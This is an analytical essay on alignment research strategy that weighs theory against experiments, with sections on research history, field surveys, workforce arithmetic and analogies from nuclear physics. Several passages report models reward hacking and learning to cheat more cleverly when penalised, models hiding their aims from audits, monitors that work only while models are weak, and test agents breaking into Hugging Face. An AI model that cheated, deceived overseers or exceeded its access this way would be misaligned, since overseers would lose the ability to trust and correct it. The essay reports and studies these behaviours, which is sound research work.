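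At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the research programme it had begun in 2017, much of which it kept private, had largely failed. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that its leaders thought alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and that it would put policy and public communication first. That judgement is mainly about time, and does not imply that the theory was wrong or that more experiments would have done better.

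MIRI also contributed to methods by supporting the research behind the 2019 essay on learned optimisation, which Garrabrant co-wrote with four others. Although MIRI is known for its mathematics, this informal essay has contributed more to current methods than the institute's theorems have.

It is still unclear whether work on natural abstractions will lead to a usable method. John Wentworth hypothesises that very different minds tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts, because those concepts summarise what is useful to know about distant parts of the world. "Tree" would be such a concept, since someone who knows that an object is a tree can predict a lot about it without knowing where each leaf is. If human values also rest on such concepts, developers might be able to find those concepts inside a model and use them as targets for its training. In experiments, the internal representations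 of different models tend to become more similar as the models improve, which fits the hypothesis. But this similarity can also have other causes, such as similar training data, and no one has used the theory to locate a concept and align a model with it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on formal explanations of what a neural network does. Testing a model on a million inputs will probably miss a failure that happens once in a billion. ARC hopes to estimate how likely such failures are from the network's structure, starting with simple assumptions and correcting them wherever the network departs from them. It also wants to use explanations to detect when a model gives its usual answer for a different reason, which might be a sign of deception.

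In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested several ways of estimating rare outputs in small language models. All of them did better than plain random sampling, but the best were versions of an established statistical technique that searches for the inputs most likely to cause the rare output. The approach closer to ARC's theory, which extrapolates from the model's internal activations, came second. In a series of posts in 2025, David Matolcsi described obstacles to finding the explanations and to both of their planned uses. One obstacle is that a language model's behaviour depends on a great many facts it has learned about the world, and a full explanation may have to account for all of them.

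ARC's research has a clearer route to practice than MIRI's did. A commenter on *PSA* who thinks highly of ARC's work says that its methods, if they succeed, would simply apply to language models. The commenter also calls the project ambitious, with different risks and rewards from incremental work. Another commenter thinks theoretical alignment work in general is in a slump because people struggle to see how it fits the way companies now build AI. ARC's work avoids this problem, but ARC hasn't yet shown that theory can beat simpler techniques.

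### Where current methods came from

Methods in use have more often drawn on alignment writing for a problem than for a technique.

RLHF has roots in both traditions. Machine learning researchers were training agents on human ratings before most alignment research existed. Farquhar and colleagues cite 2012 work by Knox and Stone that optimised human feedback in a short-sighted way, though not to prevent reward hacking. In the 2014 essay, Christiano independently sketched a version in which Hugh rates a few actions and Arthur learns to predict his ratings of the rest. Three years later, Christiano was the first author of the paper that made the approach work with modern neural networks. He and his coauthors trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons of short video clips. The paper credits earlier machine learning research for the basic procedure and gives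 concern about misaligned objectives as a reason to pursue it.

Within about five years, companies were using RLHF to train their main chat products. They had commercial reasons, since people prefer a model that follows instructions. The alignment tradition supplied some of the people and part of the motive for developing RLHF, but it doesn't deserve full credit for the method. Without the essays, machine learning researchers might well have scaled up learning from ratings anyway, perhaps a few years later.

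| Practice | Source of the technique | Contribution of alignment writing |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Earlier machine learning research on ratings and preferences | Part of the motive, and some of the main researchers |
| Training on AI feedback | An extension of human feedback by AI companies | The concern that people cannot judge everything a capable model does |
| Changing a reward after noticing bad behaviour | Trial and error | A general account of reward hacking |
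| Inoculation prompting | Experiments on how bad behaviour spreads | Little that is easy to trace |
| Audits before release | Interpretability and behavioural testing | The idea that a model might behave well in order to hide its aims |

According to Farquhar and colleagues, developers currently deal with most reward hacking through the third practice, in which someone notices that a model is cheating and changes the reward so that cheating no longer increases it. This requires no theory, but it stops working when nobody notices the cheating. Most of the conceptual work in the three lines above concerns cheating that goes unnoticed, which helps explain why companies have had so little need for its results.

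Inoculation prompting is newer, and it came from laboratory findings. Arb Research describes it as asking for mild misbehaviour during training, so that learning to misbehave a little does not make the model worse in general. Betley and others had seen a similar effect in their insecure-code experiment, where models did not become misaligned if the user in the training data had asked for the code for a computer security class. It seems unlikely that anyone would have predicted this from general arguments about goals.

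This evidence doesn't give a success rate for conceptual work. Debate, deceptive alignment and approval are famous partly because they led to something. Kirchner and colleagues' theoretical clusters contained more than 2,000 items by early 2022, and we can infer little about the rest from three successful lines of work. Tracing backwards from current practice has the opposite weakness. An engineer who picks up an idea from a forum post or a conversation may never cite it, so the table probably understates the influence of essays.

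Even a clear link between Hubinger's paper and alignment audits does not show what would have happened without the paper. By 2017, two years before it appeared, computer security researchers were already hiding backdoors in neural networks and looking for ways to detect them. They might eventually have arrived at something like an alignment audit, although they were concerned with an attacker who tampers with a model, not with a model that develops its own reasons to hide something. The paper probably led to such audits sooner and gave them a better target, but nobody can say how many years sooner.

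### How long it took

| Line | Idea | Working experiment on language models | Delay | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden objectives | 2019 | 2025 | 6 years | At Anthropic by January 2026 |
| Debate as a way to train models | 2018 | 2026 | 8 years | None known |
| Short-sighted training with approval | 2014 | 2025 | 11 years | None known |

The median delay is eight years, though the dates depend on what counts as a working method. By 2024, other researchers had trained language models to win debates, and the training made judges more accurate. Counting that result shortens the second delay to six years. The table also leaves out ideas from the past few years that may still lead to methods, and older ones that will take even longer, so the median of these three cases does not predict how long other ideas will take.

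Much of the delay came from waiting for better models. In 2018 no one could have run a debate in ordinary language between two capable AI systems, and in 2019 no language model was capable enough to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it. More engineers would not have helped much. When suitable models arrived, researchers already had a description of the problem and, for debate, a set of rules to try.

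MONA's grid world is an exception. It comes from a thought experiment that Stuart Armstrong published in 2015. Farquhar and colleagues trained the agent in it with tabular value iteration, a textbook technique decades older than Armstrong's essay. Anyone with a laptop could have run a version of this experiment in 2015 and found that a short-sighted agent does not interfere with the camera. The grid world would not have produced a method for language models, but this first test was delayed about ten years because nobody who knew the idea programmed it.

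## Do researchers want more conceptual work or less?

Alignment researchers generally find experiments more promising than theory, but hardly any of the well-known critics want people to think less about the problem. Aschenbrenner, who complained of idle talk, expected alignment to need more conceptual work than the rest of machine learning. One of the firmest defenders of experiments on current models thinks many people undervalue foundational research. Supporters of theory and supporters of experiments mainly disagree about whether researchers can learn anything from those experiments about aligning far more capable systems.

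### What researchers said in 2024

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* the ratings that about 125 alignment researchers gave the main research directions. Their employer, AE Studio, found nearly all of the respondents by posting a form on LessWrong. The company offered to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible respondent. The donations totalled a little over $3,720, enough for 93 people, so about a quarter of the respondents apparently did not qualify or did not name a recipient.

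Respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, then work on today's kinds of models, such as fine-tuning them or removing deception, and then plans to have AI systems solve alignment themselves. They were least enthusiastic about theory, which included provably safe designs and corrigibility (making systems that accept correction). When asked what their colleagues would say, they guessed this ranking correctly. Most did not think that alignment research was on track to succeed, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

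Much theoretical work appears on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so recruiting on LessWrong should have favoured theory. This makes theory's low rating more convincing. But most respondents were under 30, and only about 40 percent had been involved for two years or more, so the majority had arrived when experiments on language models were already common. People who entered the field to do such experiments will naturally find them promising.

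A funder also can't tell from a rating of promise where the next researcher should go. Someone could consider interpretability the most promising direction and still prefer to hire a theorist, because interpretability already has a hundred people and theory has a dozen.

Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability were popular because progress there is tangible, measurable and prestigious. They warn against concluding that theorists should all switch to interpretability. They also have a stake in the question, since AE Studio pursues neglected approaches and they expect most of these to fall into the unpopular theory category. The ratings predate the disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in 2025, and interpretability might be rated lower today.

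### The case for experiments

In March 2023, Aschenbrenner wrote that deep learning had advanced through experiments and intuition rather than sophisticated theory, and he expected alignment to do the same. Several of deep learning's biggest improvements were simple tricks. For example, adding a layer's input *x* to its output *f*(*x*), to give *f*(*x*) + *x*, makes very deep networks easier to train. He therefore doubted that ARC would solve alignment with mathematical proofs, although he respected its founder, Paul Christiano, and thought Christiano's earlier conceptual work was useful.

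The comparison is imperfect because an engineer who tries a trick to make a network more accurate can see within days whether it worked, while an alignment researcher may see a score rise because the model has learned to recognise the test. Aschenbrenner partly allowed for this, since he wanted conceptual thinking to guide the choice of experiments. His example of good work was a prototype for detecting, without human supervision, whether a model was being honest.

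Aschenbrenner was also unhappy with the AI companies' own plan, which was to improve RLHF step by step and then use AI systems to help with the rest. He thought it was the most plausible plan available but said it should be the backup. By June 2024, in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he had moved closer to the companies' plan. He argued that people could not align a vastly superhuman system directly and would have to align somewhat superhuman ones well enough to hand the research over to them. He still preferred experiments.

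Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote in a 2022 LessWrong discussion that she expected experiments to make up the vast majority of the technical work needed to prevent an AI takeover, and to deserve most of the credit. She was sceptical of most theoretical alignment research she had seen, with ARC's work the main exception. She noted that she was married to ARC's founder and said she would understand if others were sceptical of its work too.

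But Cotra also thought there was much less good empirical work than there could be, partly because many of the people doing it did not share her view of the problem and so worked on difficulties she considered less central. This criticism is close to what advocates of theory say. It implies that an experimenter who does not first understand the problem well may waste months.

Another participant replied that five years of empirical alignment research had mostly made AI systems more capable, with almost no progress on alignment outside interpretability, and asked how Cotra could dismiss theory when theory had established that there was a problem. Cotra answered that she valued arguments that identified the problem, such as the thesis that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, but saw much less value in attempts to solve it with theories of logical uncertainty or of agents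 embedded in their environment. She compared the early writers to a company's founders, who often end up with about 10 percent of the shares once the company has grown.

Cotra also explained why good experimental papers may look dull to people who want insights. Suppose a company learns to have one model criticise another's answers. The paper may not change anyone's view of alignment, but the team now has working code and practical experience that the next team can build on. By this standard, a paper can be useful even if a reader learns nothing from it. The same is rarely true of essays about the problem, because they influence later work mainly through what readers learn from them.

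The comment's agreement score fell to −16, which surprised her. Only three people had voted by then, and LessWrong gives more weight to the votes of established users, so the score is weak evidence of what the field thought. Her remarks on theory were about the work under way in 2022, and she might judge today's theory differently.

### Wentworth's postmortem

John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, made the opposite complaint in December 2024. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he argues that most researchers work on easy problems rather than ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

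Wentworth offers two explanations, the first of which is selection. He imagines two researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The problem is how to get a model to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors its overseers rely on. She comes to understand why this is hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves to policy. Bob spends the same months on debate, produces some small results and keeps his funding. In this way, the field can fill up with people working on easier problems even if nobody prefers them.

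The effect can be large. Suppose 50 newcomers a year start on a hard problem and 50 on an easier one, and each year 30 percent of the people working on the hard problem continue, compared with 90 percent on the easier one. The field will eventually have about 71 people on the hard problem and 500 on the easier one. Selection would work the same way if the easier problem were the right one to work on, as Wentworth acknowledges, so the model can explain why theorists are scarce without showing whether the field needs more of them.

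His other explanation is psychological. His example is a newcomer called Carol, who briefly considers whether one could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all, has no idea where to begin, and turns to something easier. She finds a reason only afterwards, for instance that her work will help align near-term systems and those systems can do the rest. Wentworth expects that if someone refuted her reason, she would find another. The explanation is hard to test, because a researcher with a good reason for working on an easier problem would look much the same from outside.

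Wentworth thinks the remedy is different people. He blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which mostly attract ordinary science and engineering students. In his experience, making progress on the hard problems takes roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist, with or without the degree. He would like such people to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, and cites the ILIAD conference on alignment theory as an early example. He does not think only theorists can make progress.

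Later reviews on LessWrong were divided. One reviewer thought the post did more harm than good because it got facts wrong about the technical background of people entering the field and mistook sensible choices of tractable problems for avoidance. The reviewer added that most work in many fields is poor and a few people do good work anyway, so alignment would be unusual if it did better. Another found the account of recruitment and avoidance insightful but objected to the post's picture of research, arguing that people with good judgement can also do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at a solution. An organiser of the ILIAD conference was uncomfortable with the praise for it and defended sparse autoencoders, debate and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour as worthwhile.

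Wentworth says he takes the main claim mostly as given and leaves the arguments for it to other posts. The postmortem therefore adds a plausible mechanism but little evidence that the popular problems are the wrong ones. His example of the easy option, debate, shows how much depends on whether they are. Kenton and colleagues have since shown that debate can help a weak judge train a model, but Wentworth could accept this result and still deny that weak judges are the main obstacle.

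A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* suggests a simpler reason for the shortage of theorists: when MIRI, which had created the agent foundations agenda, more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that any work of that kind was doomed. If so, some people left theory because one institute failed, regardless of the merits of other theoretical approaches.

### A dispute over who works on alignment

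On 12 June 2026, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett published *PSA*, originally titled "Almost nobody is working on alignment". They had talked to someone who assumed that much of the safety community was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI, and they wanted to correct this impression. Their list of who was doing this work included ARC, probably a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered academics and independent researchers, and it ended with two question marks. They described most other safety research, including evaluations, control and policy, as indirect.

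After criticism, they called the original title unnecessarily provocative and added the words "directly" and "superintelligent". They acknowledged that much or all of the other research ultimately aims at aligned superintelligence, and said they were neutral about whether the division of labour was a mistake. Neither of them works on alignment by their own definition. Their revised, narrower claim is that not much work unarguably tries to solve alignment for superintelligent systems.

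In the most substantial reply to *PSA*, a commenter puts the number of people doing direct alignment work at "a few hundred", counting research on supervising capable models, how training generalises, interpretability, and provoking bad behaviour in tests. This figure is compatible with McAleese's estimate of about 600 technical staff across all of AI safety. It is also compatible with Nguyen and Barnett's short list, because the two sides roughly agree on who does what but disagree about which work counts as direct alignment work.

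According to the same commenter, researchers have worked much more on gradual improvements than on methods that would work at any level of capability. Part of the reason is a plan to align slightly superhuman systems first and keep improving the methods as AI advances. The commenter considers this plan reasonable, and might even recommend deliberately building misaligned models to study as the best way to work on alignment. But someone who supports this experimental work can still want more theory. The commenter also sees a real chance that such methods will fail when AI progress accelerates, and thinks that machine learning researchers, policymakers and the effective altruism community predictably underrate foundational work.

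Other readers questioned where Nguyen and Barnett had drawn the line. One asked why ARC's speculative attempt to explain neural networks counted as alignment while interpretability research with existing techniques did not. Another had some sympathy for the distinction and suggested it probably rested on the idea that people who set out to align current systems will be drawn to techniques that work only because the systems are weak, since those are the easiest to find. Readers also proposed adding CORAL, Softmax and teams at Anthropic and OpenAI to the list, among others, and one was confused that MIRI was missing.

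Debate was again a point of disagreement. Nguyen and Barnett had included some of Google DeepMind's debate research among the few direct efforts, but Wentworth used debate as the example of an easy problem. A commenter objected that debate clearly would not work at every level of capability, and so belonged on the list no more than other work on current models did. People who worry about superintelligence evidently disagree about which research addresses it, so a funder who wanted to support "the hard problem" would have to choose between their lists.

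One reply proposed the term "meta-alignment" for research that should help others align AI but contains no plan for doing so. DeepMind's pragmatic interpretability would be an example. The term describes much of the field fairly, including most of the empirical work that critics of theory admire, and it doesn't imply that these researchers aren't working on alignment at all.

Commenters also disagreed about what theorists had believed. One claimed that five years earlier people had assumed human-level AI would require a fundamental understanding of intelligence, and that theory lost its purpose when language models proved this wrong. Another replied by quoting something they had written ten years earlier, in which they argued that large neural networks trained with reinforcement learning might reach human level without new ideas about how intelligence works, and that alignment research should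 probably concentrate on this possibility. At least some theory was therefore meant for systems like today's from the start, and the success of language models is not a reason to abandon it.

### Do lessons from current models carry over?

If alignment methods that work on current models will also work on much more capable ones, every good experiment is direct progress, and conceptual work is useful mainly for choosing experiments. If they won't, a large group of researchers could keep improving their experimental results and still be unprepared for more capable models.

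Optimists point to what language models have learned from human writing. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (March 2026), the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says that this training gives models a fairly good understanding of human values. Anthropic relies on that understanding when it gives Claude a written constitution, since principles about being helpful or harmless are of little use to a system that does not know what the words mean. Earlier writers feared that developers would have to specify human values from scratch. Later models trained on the same kind of text will probably understand values at least as well as current ones. However, a model can understand human values without acting on them, and a deceptive model would need to understand them too.

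The best argument for carry-over, which doesn't depend on any particular technique, is that new models have usually been only somewhat more capable than the ones before, and developers can learn from failures as bridge builders do from collapses. Developers also may not need a method that works for every conceivable system. A commenter on *PSA* points out that aligning the earliest superintelligent systems could be much easier and might be enough, provided those systems have time to work out how to align their successors.

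Pessimists reply that a method can succeed because the model is weak. A monitor catches lies that the model cannot yet disguise, and a human rater scores an answer correctly because they can still follow it. Once the model is clearly more capable than its overseers, both conditions may disappear at about the same time. The bridge comparison assumes that people survive the collapse and know that it happened, but a powerful system that escapes correction may leave no chance to try again.

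Recent experience gives this worry some support. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, report that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Wiblin describes ARC's theory as a backup plan in case today's methods fail completely. On this view, theory can be worth developing even for someone who expects those methods to work.

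The two sides disagree about how many failures developers will catch in time, and a simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that alignment methods have a 90 percent chance of carrying over from one generation of models to the next, and that any failure is a disaster. The chance of getting through five generations is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. Now suppose that developers notice and repair nine failures out of ten before serious harm results. The chance of getting through each generation is then 99 percent, and the chance of getting through all five is 95 percent. The methods break equally often in both cases, so an optimist can accept that present methods will break and still expect developers to catch most failures in time.

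The same incident can therefore support both sides. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Christiano and Wiblin argue that the episode developed in almost the same way as an attempted AI takeover would, though the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or try to take over completely. An optimist can answer that people discovered what had happened and can learn from it, while a pessimist will ask how often a more capable group of agents would leave evidence behind.

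Some theorists take the pessimistic argument further. A commenter on *PSA* concedes that theory without tests is very hard and has a poor record, but maintains that experiments on aligning superintelligence would require building the system that kills everyone. The commenter therefore prefers theory, even though it will probably fail. But this argument doesn't rule out experiments on current systems. Another participant makes roughly this point, adding that people can delay superintelligence only for a limited time and that work on weaker systems is the realistic option.

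The companies that run most of the experiments do not claim to have solved alignment. Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as saying that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, likewise believes that no lab has sufficiently solved alignment and monitoring. These statements suggest that existing work is not enough, but the field could be short of good experiments as easily as theory.

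*How hard a problem is alignment* takes a middle position. It counts progress on language models as real progress and estimates that the field has done perhaps 10 to 20 percent of what is needed. It bases this estimate on the effort that earlier engineering projects took, and ranks alignment as harder than the steam engine and probably easier than the Apollo programme. Because the remaining work may not be finished in time, the paper calls for the field to more than double its growth rate and, if possible, gain extra time. The percentage is a guess, but anyone who accepts it has reason to hire both theorists and experimenters.

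Researchers could test parts of the disagreement. The clearest evidence that methods carry over to new models would come from fixing a method on one generation and correctly predicting, in writing, how well it will work on the next. They might predict that an auditing tool built for 2025 models will find hidden aims just as often in 2027 models. If such predictions held for several generations, and developers found nearly all serious misbehaviour before release, the case for relying on experiments would be much stronger.

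If the pessimists are right, some methods will work well on several generations of models and then fail suddenly, with no warning in the earlier results. Developers will also learn of more failures late, from outsiders or by accident. A gradual decline would be weaker evidence for pessimism, because people can see it coming. The decline that Engels and others found in oversight games is evidence against the idea that methods simply carry over to later models, but it fits the optimists' expectation that problems will be visible.

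Researchers can approximate the hardest case, in which humans judge a superhuman model, by having a weak model judge a stronger one on questions whose answers the researchers know, as Kenton and colleagues did with mathematics. They can then widen the difference in ability. If a method keeps working as the difference grows, there is more reason to expect it to work in the hardest case. Mathematics is an easy subject for this test because its answers are clear and the model has little incentive to hide anything. A more demanding version would use a strong model trained to deceive its judge.

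## Would moving effort to engineering speed up methods?

If every theorist in technical AI safety became an engineer, methods would be ready only slightly sooner. In the 2025 headcount, 12 of 604 full-time equivalents work mainly on theory. If all 12 switched and were immediately as productive as the other 592, the workforce outside theory would grow by about 2 percent. If progress is proportional to the number of people, a method that would have taken ten years would be ready about ten weeks early. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical staff grow by 21 percent a year, so ordinary recruitment adds 12 people roughly every five weeks.

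The gain would be larger in a field with more conceptual researchers. If they are a share *s* of the staff, moving them all to engineering increases the engineering workforce by a fraction *s*/(1 − *s*). The generous count of 41 conceptual researchers gives a gain of 7 percent. If they were 30 percent of the staff, the gain would be 43 percent, and the ten-year method would take seven years. The 64 percent share of posts and papers is not a share of people, and using it as *s* would wrongly imply that the engineering workforce would almost triple.

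Moving money would achieve even less than moving people, because theorists cost less than experimenters. If an experimenter costs twice as much as a theorist, moving all funding for the 12 theorists to experiments would raise the budget for experiments by 1 percent.

### If experiments need ideas

These sums assume that conceptual work contributes nothing to methods. A fairer model lets the two kinds of work depend on each other, since experimenters who misunderstand the problem may test the wrong thing, and an idea helps nobody until someone tries it. Economists often describe two such inputs with a formula that here becomes

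progress = *s*ᵃ × (1 − *s*)¹⁻ᵃ,

where *s* is the conceptual share of all effort and *a* is the weight of conceptual work, between 0 and 1. Doubling conceptual effort while leaving experimental effort alone multiplies progress by 2ᵃ. That is 7 percent more progress if *a* is 0.1 and 23 percent more if *a* is 0.3.

To find the best share, take the logarithm of progress, *a* ln *s* + (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *s*). Its slope is *a*/*s* − (1 − *a*)/(1 − *s*), which is zero when *s* = *a*. The best share is therefore equal to the weight. Other shares lose some of the progress that the field could have made with the same people:

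| Conceptual share of effort | Progress lost if *a* = 0.1 | Progress lost if *a* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 44% |
| 7% | 1% | 21% |
| 10% | none | 14% |
| 30% | 11% | none |
| 64% | 47% | 21% |

This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured *a* and the answer depends on its value. A field that spends 30 percent of its effort on conceptual work has too many theorists if *a* is 0.1 and the right number if *a* is 0.3. Measuring *a* would be slow, because a funder who doubled the number of theorists might have to wait six to eleven years to see any difference, as in the three cases of ideas that became methods.

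At a share of 2 percent, more conceptual work could help much more than more engineering. More engineering would help only if *a* is below 0.02, and even if *a* is zero, the gain is still only 2 percent. More conceptual work would speed up progress by 9 percent if *a* is 0.1 and by 78 percent if *a* is 0.3.

However, the formula overstates the importance of theory when the share is small. It implies that progress would stop if the last theorist left, whereas experimenters could go on using old ideas for years. For example, Kenton and colleagues trained a model in 2026 with a version of rules that Irving and colleagues had proposed in 2018. Experimenters also have ideas. If each of the other 592 people spends a tenth of their time on conceptual work, the true share is 12 percent, not 2 percent. The loss is then negligible if *a* is 0.1, and 11 percent if *a* is 0.3. The case for hiring many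 more theorists is therefore weaker than the first row of the table suggests, but it is still stronger than the case for moving existing theorists to engineering.

### What limits empirical work

Both calculations assume that theorists can become engineers, and some can. At ARC, which does mathematical work, Wu and Hilton tested ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs from small language models. But many theorists would start as beginners in machine learning engineering, and safety organisations already have more beginners than they can supervise.

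In the last quarter of 2025, MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers under experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so organisations often cannot grow even when they have the money. They look for people who need little supervision, and they rely on recommendations from colleagues they trust because hiring the wrong person would do serious harm.

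This shortage would reduce the 2 percent gain. Suppose that in the first year each of the 12 former theorists does half as much work as an experienced engineer and takes up a tenth of a senior researcher's time. If an hour of senior time is worth two ordinary hours, the field gains 12 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 3.6 FTEs, or 0.6 percent. If each newcomer needed a quarter of a senior researcher's time, the first-year gain would be zero.

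MATS found that at the leading AI companies, turning safety researchers' tested ideas into parts of a product is a separate job, done by engineers. An engineer who reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. The job takes senior software skills that people usually acquire over years in industry, and the companies mostly fill it from their own engineering staff. According to the interview report, this work "cannot be studied outside frontier labs". If a method is already waiting to go into a product, a theorist who becomes an engineer at a non-profit will not get it there sooner.

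Engineers outside the AI companies are also limited by their access to models. One commenter on *PSA* thinks outside organisations have become less able to help because companies share less than they used to, and outsiders often cannot use the biggest models, let alone train them. The commenter says some outsiders do have access, but considers it limited compared with what a team inside Anthropic or OpenAI has. This could limit how much extra engineering speeds up methods, because several of the methods that critics admire require training a model, and an engineer who can only send it questions cannot develop them.

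Computing power is presumably a constraint too, though the evidence is weaker. The interviewees wanted programmes to give trainees access to shared computing clusters and practice with large codebases, and the Alignment Project offered cloud credits as well as grants. Neither fact shows how much faster experimenters would work with twice as much computing power. A larger workforce would also have to share the available computing power.

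A few of the larger organisations in the interviews had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount rules prevented them from hiring.

Managers and support staff may be scarcer than engineers in some places. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) says hiring holds organisations back and encourages readers to consider operations and management. Ryan Kidd of MATS made a similar point on the podcast Into AI Safety, saying that an easy way to build the field is to train "amplifiers", who make other researchers more productive, for example by managing projects. The term comes from 31 interviews that MATS published in May 2024, as do "iterators", who develop an existing research agenda through experiments, and "connectors", who create new agendas.

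In 2024, small organisations and the safety teams of the large AI companies most wanted iterators, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted amplifiers. By late 2025, iterators were still in strong demand, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over routine experiments. MATS suggests that training people who can set agendas may have a higher expected value than training more people to work on existing ones. A connector need not be a theorist, since someone can start a new agenda by running an unusual experiment. But people who have thought hard about what could go wrong may do more for methods by choosing experiments than by running them.

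These sources have obvious weaknesses. MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Both organizations also have an interest in the conclusions, since MATS depends on donations to train newcomers, which is part of the remedy, and 80,000 Hours is in the business of giving career advice. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, someone on the MATS side replied that nobody had formally checked and that past predictions had been "directionally correct". The forecast about connectors is therefore little more than an informed guess. The shortage of supervisors is better supported, because hiring managers see it directly and gain nothing from inventing it.

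### Theory and experiment in other sciences

In the replies to *PSA*, commenters argue at length about whether theory or trial and error has done more for science. The dispute began when one claimed that since the eighteenth century nearly every major branch of science had grown out of trial and error guided by a narrow understanding, and that abstract theory had usually come much later. If this is right, alignment researchers could expect to make progress the same way.

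Another participant cited general relativity as a counterexample. Einstein proposed in 1907 that nobody can tell gravity from acceleration by local measurements, and he published his equations in 1915. Physicists did not detect the gravitational waves he had predicted until a century later. The first commenter called this the well-known exception, and added that relativity as a whole had started from experiments that contradicted older physics. Einstein could also test his equations immediately, since astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. Alignment theorists have no comparable measurement to explain, so their theories could stay wrong for much longer.

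Nuclear reactors are a more useful case because people were trying to build something that might be dangerous. In *Piles of piles*, Reed (2020) counts about 90 "piles", the early reactors and test assemblies that physicists in six countries built between 1939 and 1946. The physicists wanted a self-sustaining chain reaction, in which neutrons released by splitting uranium atoms split further atoms. Whether the reaction sustained itself depended on the reproduction factor *k*, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1.

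Nobody could calculate *k* from first principles, partly because tiny impurities absorbed neutrons. Enrico Fermi's group therefore built a series of 29 test piles and measured it:

| Test pile | Change | *k* |
|---|---|---|
| No. 1, spring 1942 | Uranium oxide in iron cans | 0.87 |
| No. 2 | Pressed lumps of oxide without cans | 0.918 |
| No. 9 | Much purer oxide | just above 1 |
| No. 10 | A different uranium oxide | 1.014 |
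| No. 29, late 1942 | Pure uranium metal in some layers | 1.09 |

Much of this was trial and error, but the physicists knew which number to measure and what value it had to reach. They often calculated *k* as if the pile were infinitely large, so they could use a harmless small pile to test whether a large one would work. When they built the first pile meant to sustain a reaction, Fermi measured its neutron activity once a day, plotted the results against the number of layers and extended the curve to predict that the reaction would sustain itself at the 56th layer. The group added a 57th to be sure, and on 2 December 1942 the pile sustained a reaction.

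Moving people from essays to experiments does not necessarily bring a field closer to the truth, because experiments can also mislead. In January 1941, in the same history, Walther Bothe measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable for a reactor. The error did a great deal of harm to the German programme, which turned to heavy water, a material that was hard to obtain. Reed also blames rival research groups, reduced funding and Allied bombing for the programme's failure. Meanwhile, Fermi's group measured neutron absorption in 13 types of graphite and studied boron, a common contaminant.

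The commenters on *PSA* disagreed about how much the physicists had understood. The commenter who defended trial and error first said there was no developed theory of reactors before the Chicago pile. Another pointed out that Fermi's colleagues already knew about reproduction factors, slow neutrons and control rods. The first commenter then withdrew the claim, applied it instead to the piles of 1939 to 1941, and asked whether alignment researchers today know more or less than those physicists did.

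Alignment researchers probably know less than Fermi's team did in the respect that matters most. No measurement on a weak model reliably predicts how a much more capable model will behave, the way *k* measured in a small pile predicted whether a larger one would sustain a chain reaction. Without such a measurement, researchers can improve a score for years and not know whether they are getting closer to their goal. In December 1941, Arthur Compton, who ran the American pile work, planned for a chain reaction by October 1942 and a pilot plant by October 1943. Both came within about two months of his dates. No one could responsibly write such a schedule for aligning a superintelligent system. Finding the right quantity to measure would be partly conceptual work, but checking that it predicts anything requires a long series of experiments like Fermi's.

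Theory played a larger part in the development of stealth aircraft. In the mid-1970s, Denys Overholser of Lockheed read a translated Soviet physics paper and realised that engineers could calculate an aircraft's radar reflections before building it, according to Lockheed Martin's *Denys Overholser* (2026). His program, Echo 1, could make those calculations in only two dimensions, according to DARPA's *Stealth*, so the designers gave the aircraft flat facets instead of smooth curves. DARPA, the American defence research agency, had Lockheed and its rival Northrop build non-flying models and test them on a radar range. Lockheed won the contract, and its aircraft flew by the end of 1977.

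*How stealth works*, an essay that came up in the dispute, reports an expert's estimate that shape reduced the radar signal by a factor of about a thousand, while absorbent materials reduced it by a factor of ten. The essayist later recalled that the expert was probably Overholser, who had good reason to favor shape. As a rough check, the essayist noted that an earlier spy plane, the SR-71, used absorbent coatings and some shaping but still looked as large on radar as a small private plane. This supports the claim that shape mattered more than materials, but not the exact factors.

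One participant in the dispute proposed judging whether theory or experimentation matters more by imagining that either one becomes extremely expensive and asking whether the product is still possible. The participant guessed that stealth aircraft and atomic bombs would have been possible with hardly any experiments, at perhaps 10 to 100 times the cost, but impossible by trial and error without theory. This seems doubtful for the bomb because, as the defender of trial and error pointed out, designers needed measurements that theory could not supply, such as the average number of neutrons released per fission. The guess is more plausible for stealth, because Echo 1 used equations for radio waves that physicists had tested for generations, but DARPA still insisted on radar range tests before it paid for an aircraft.

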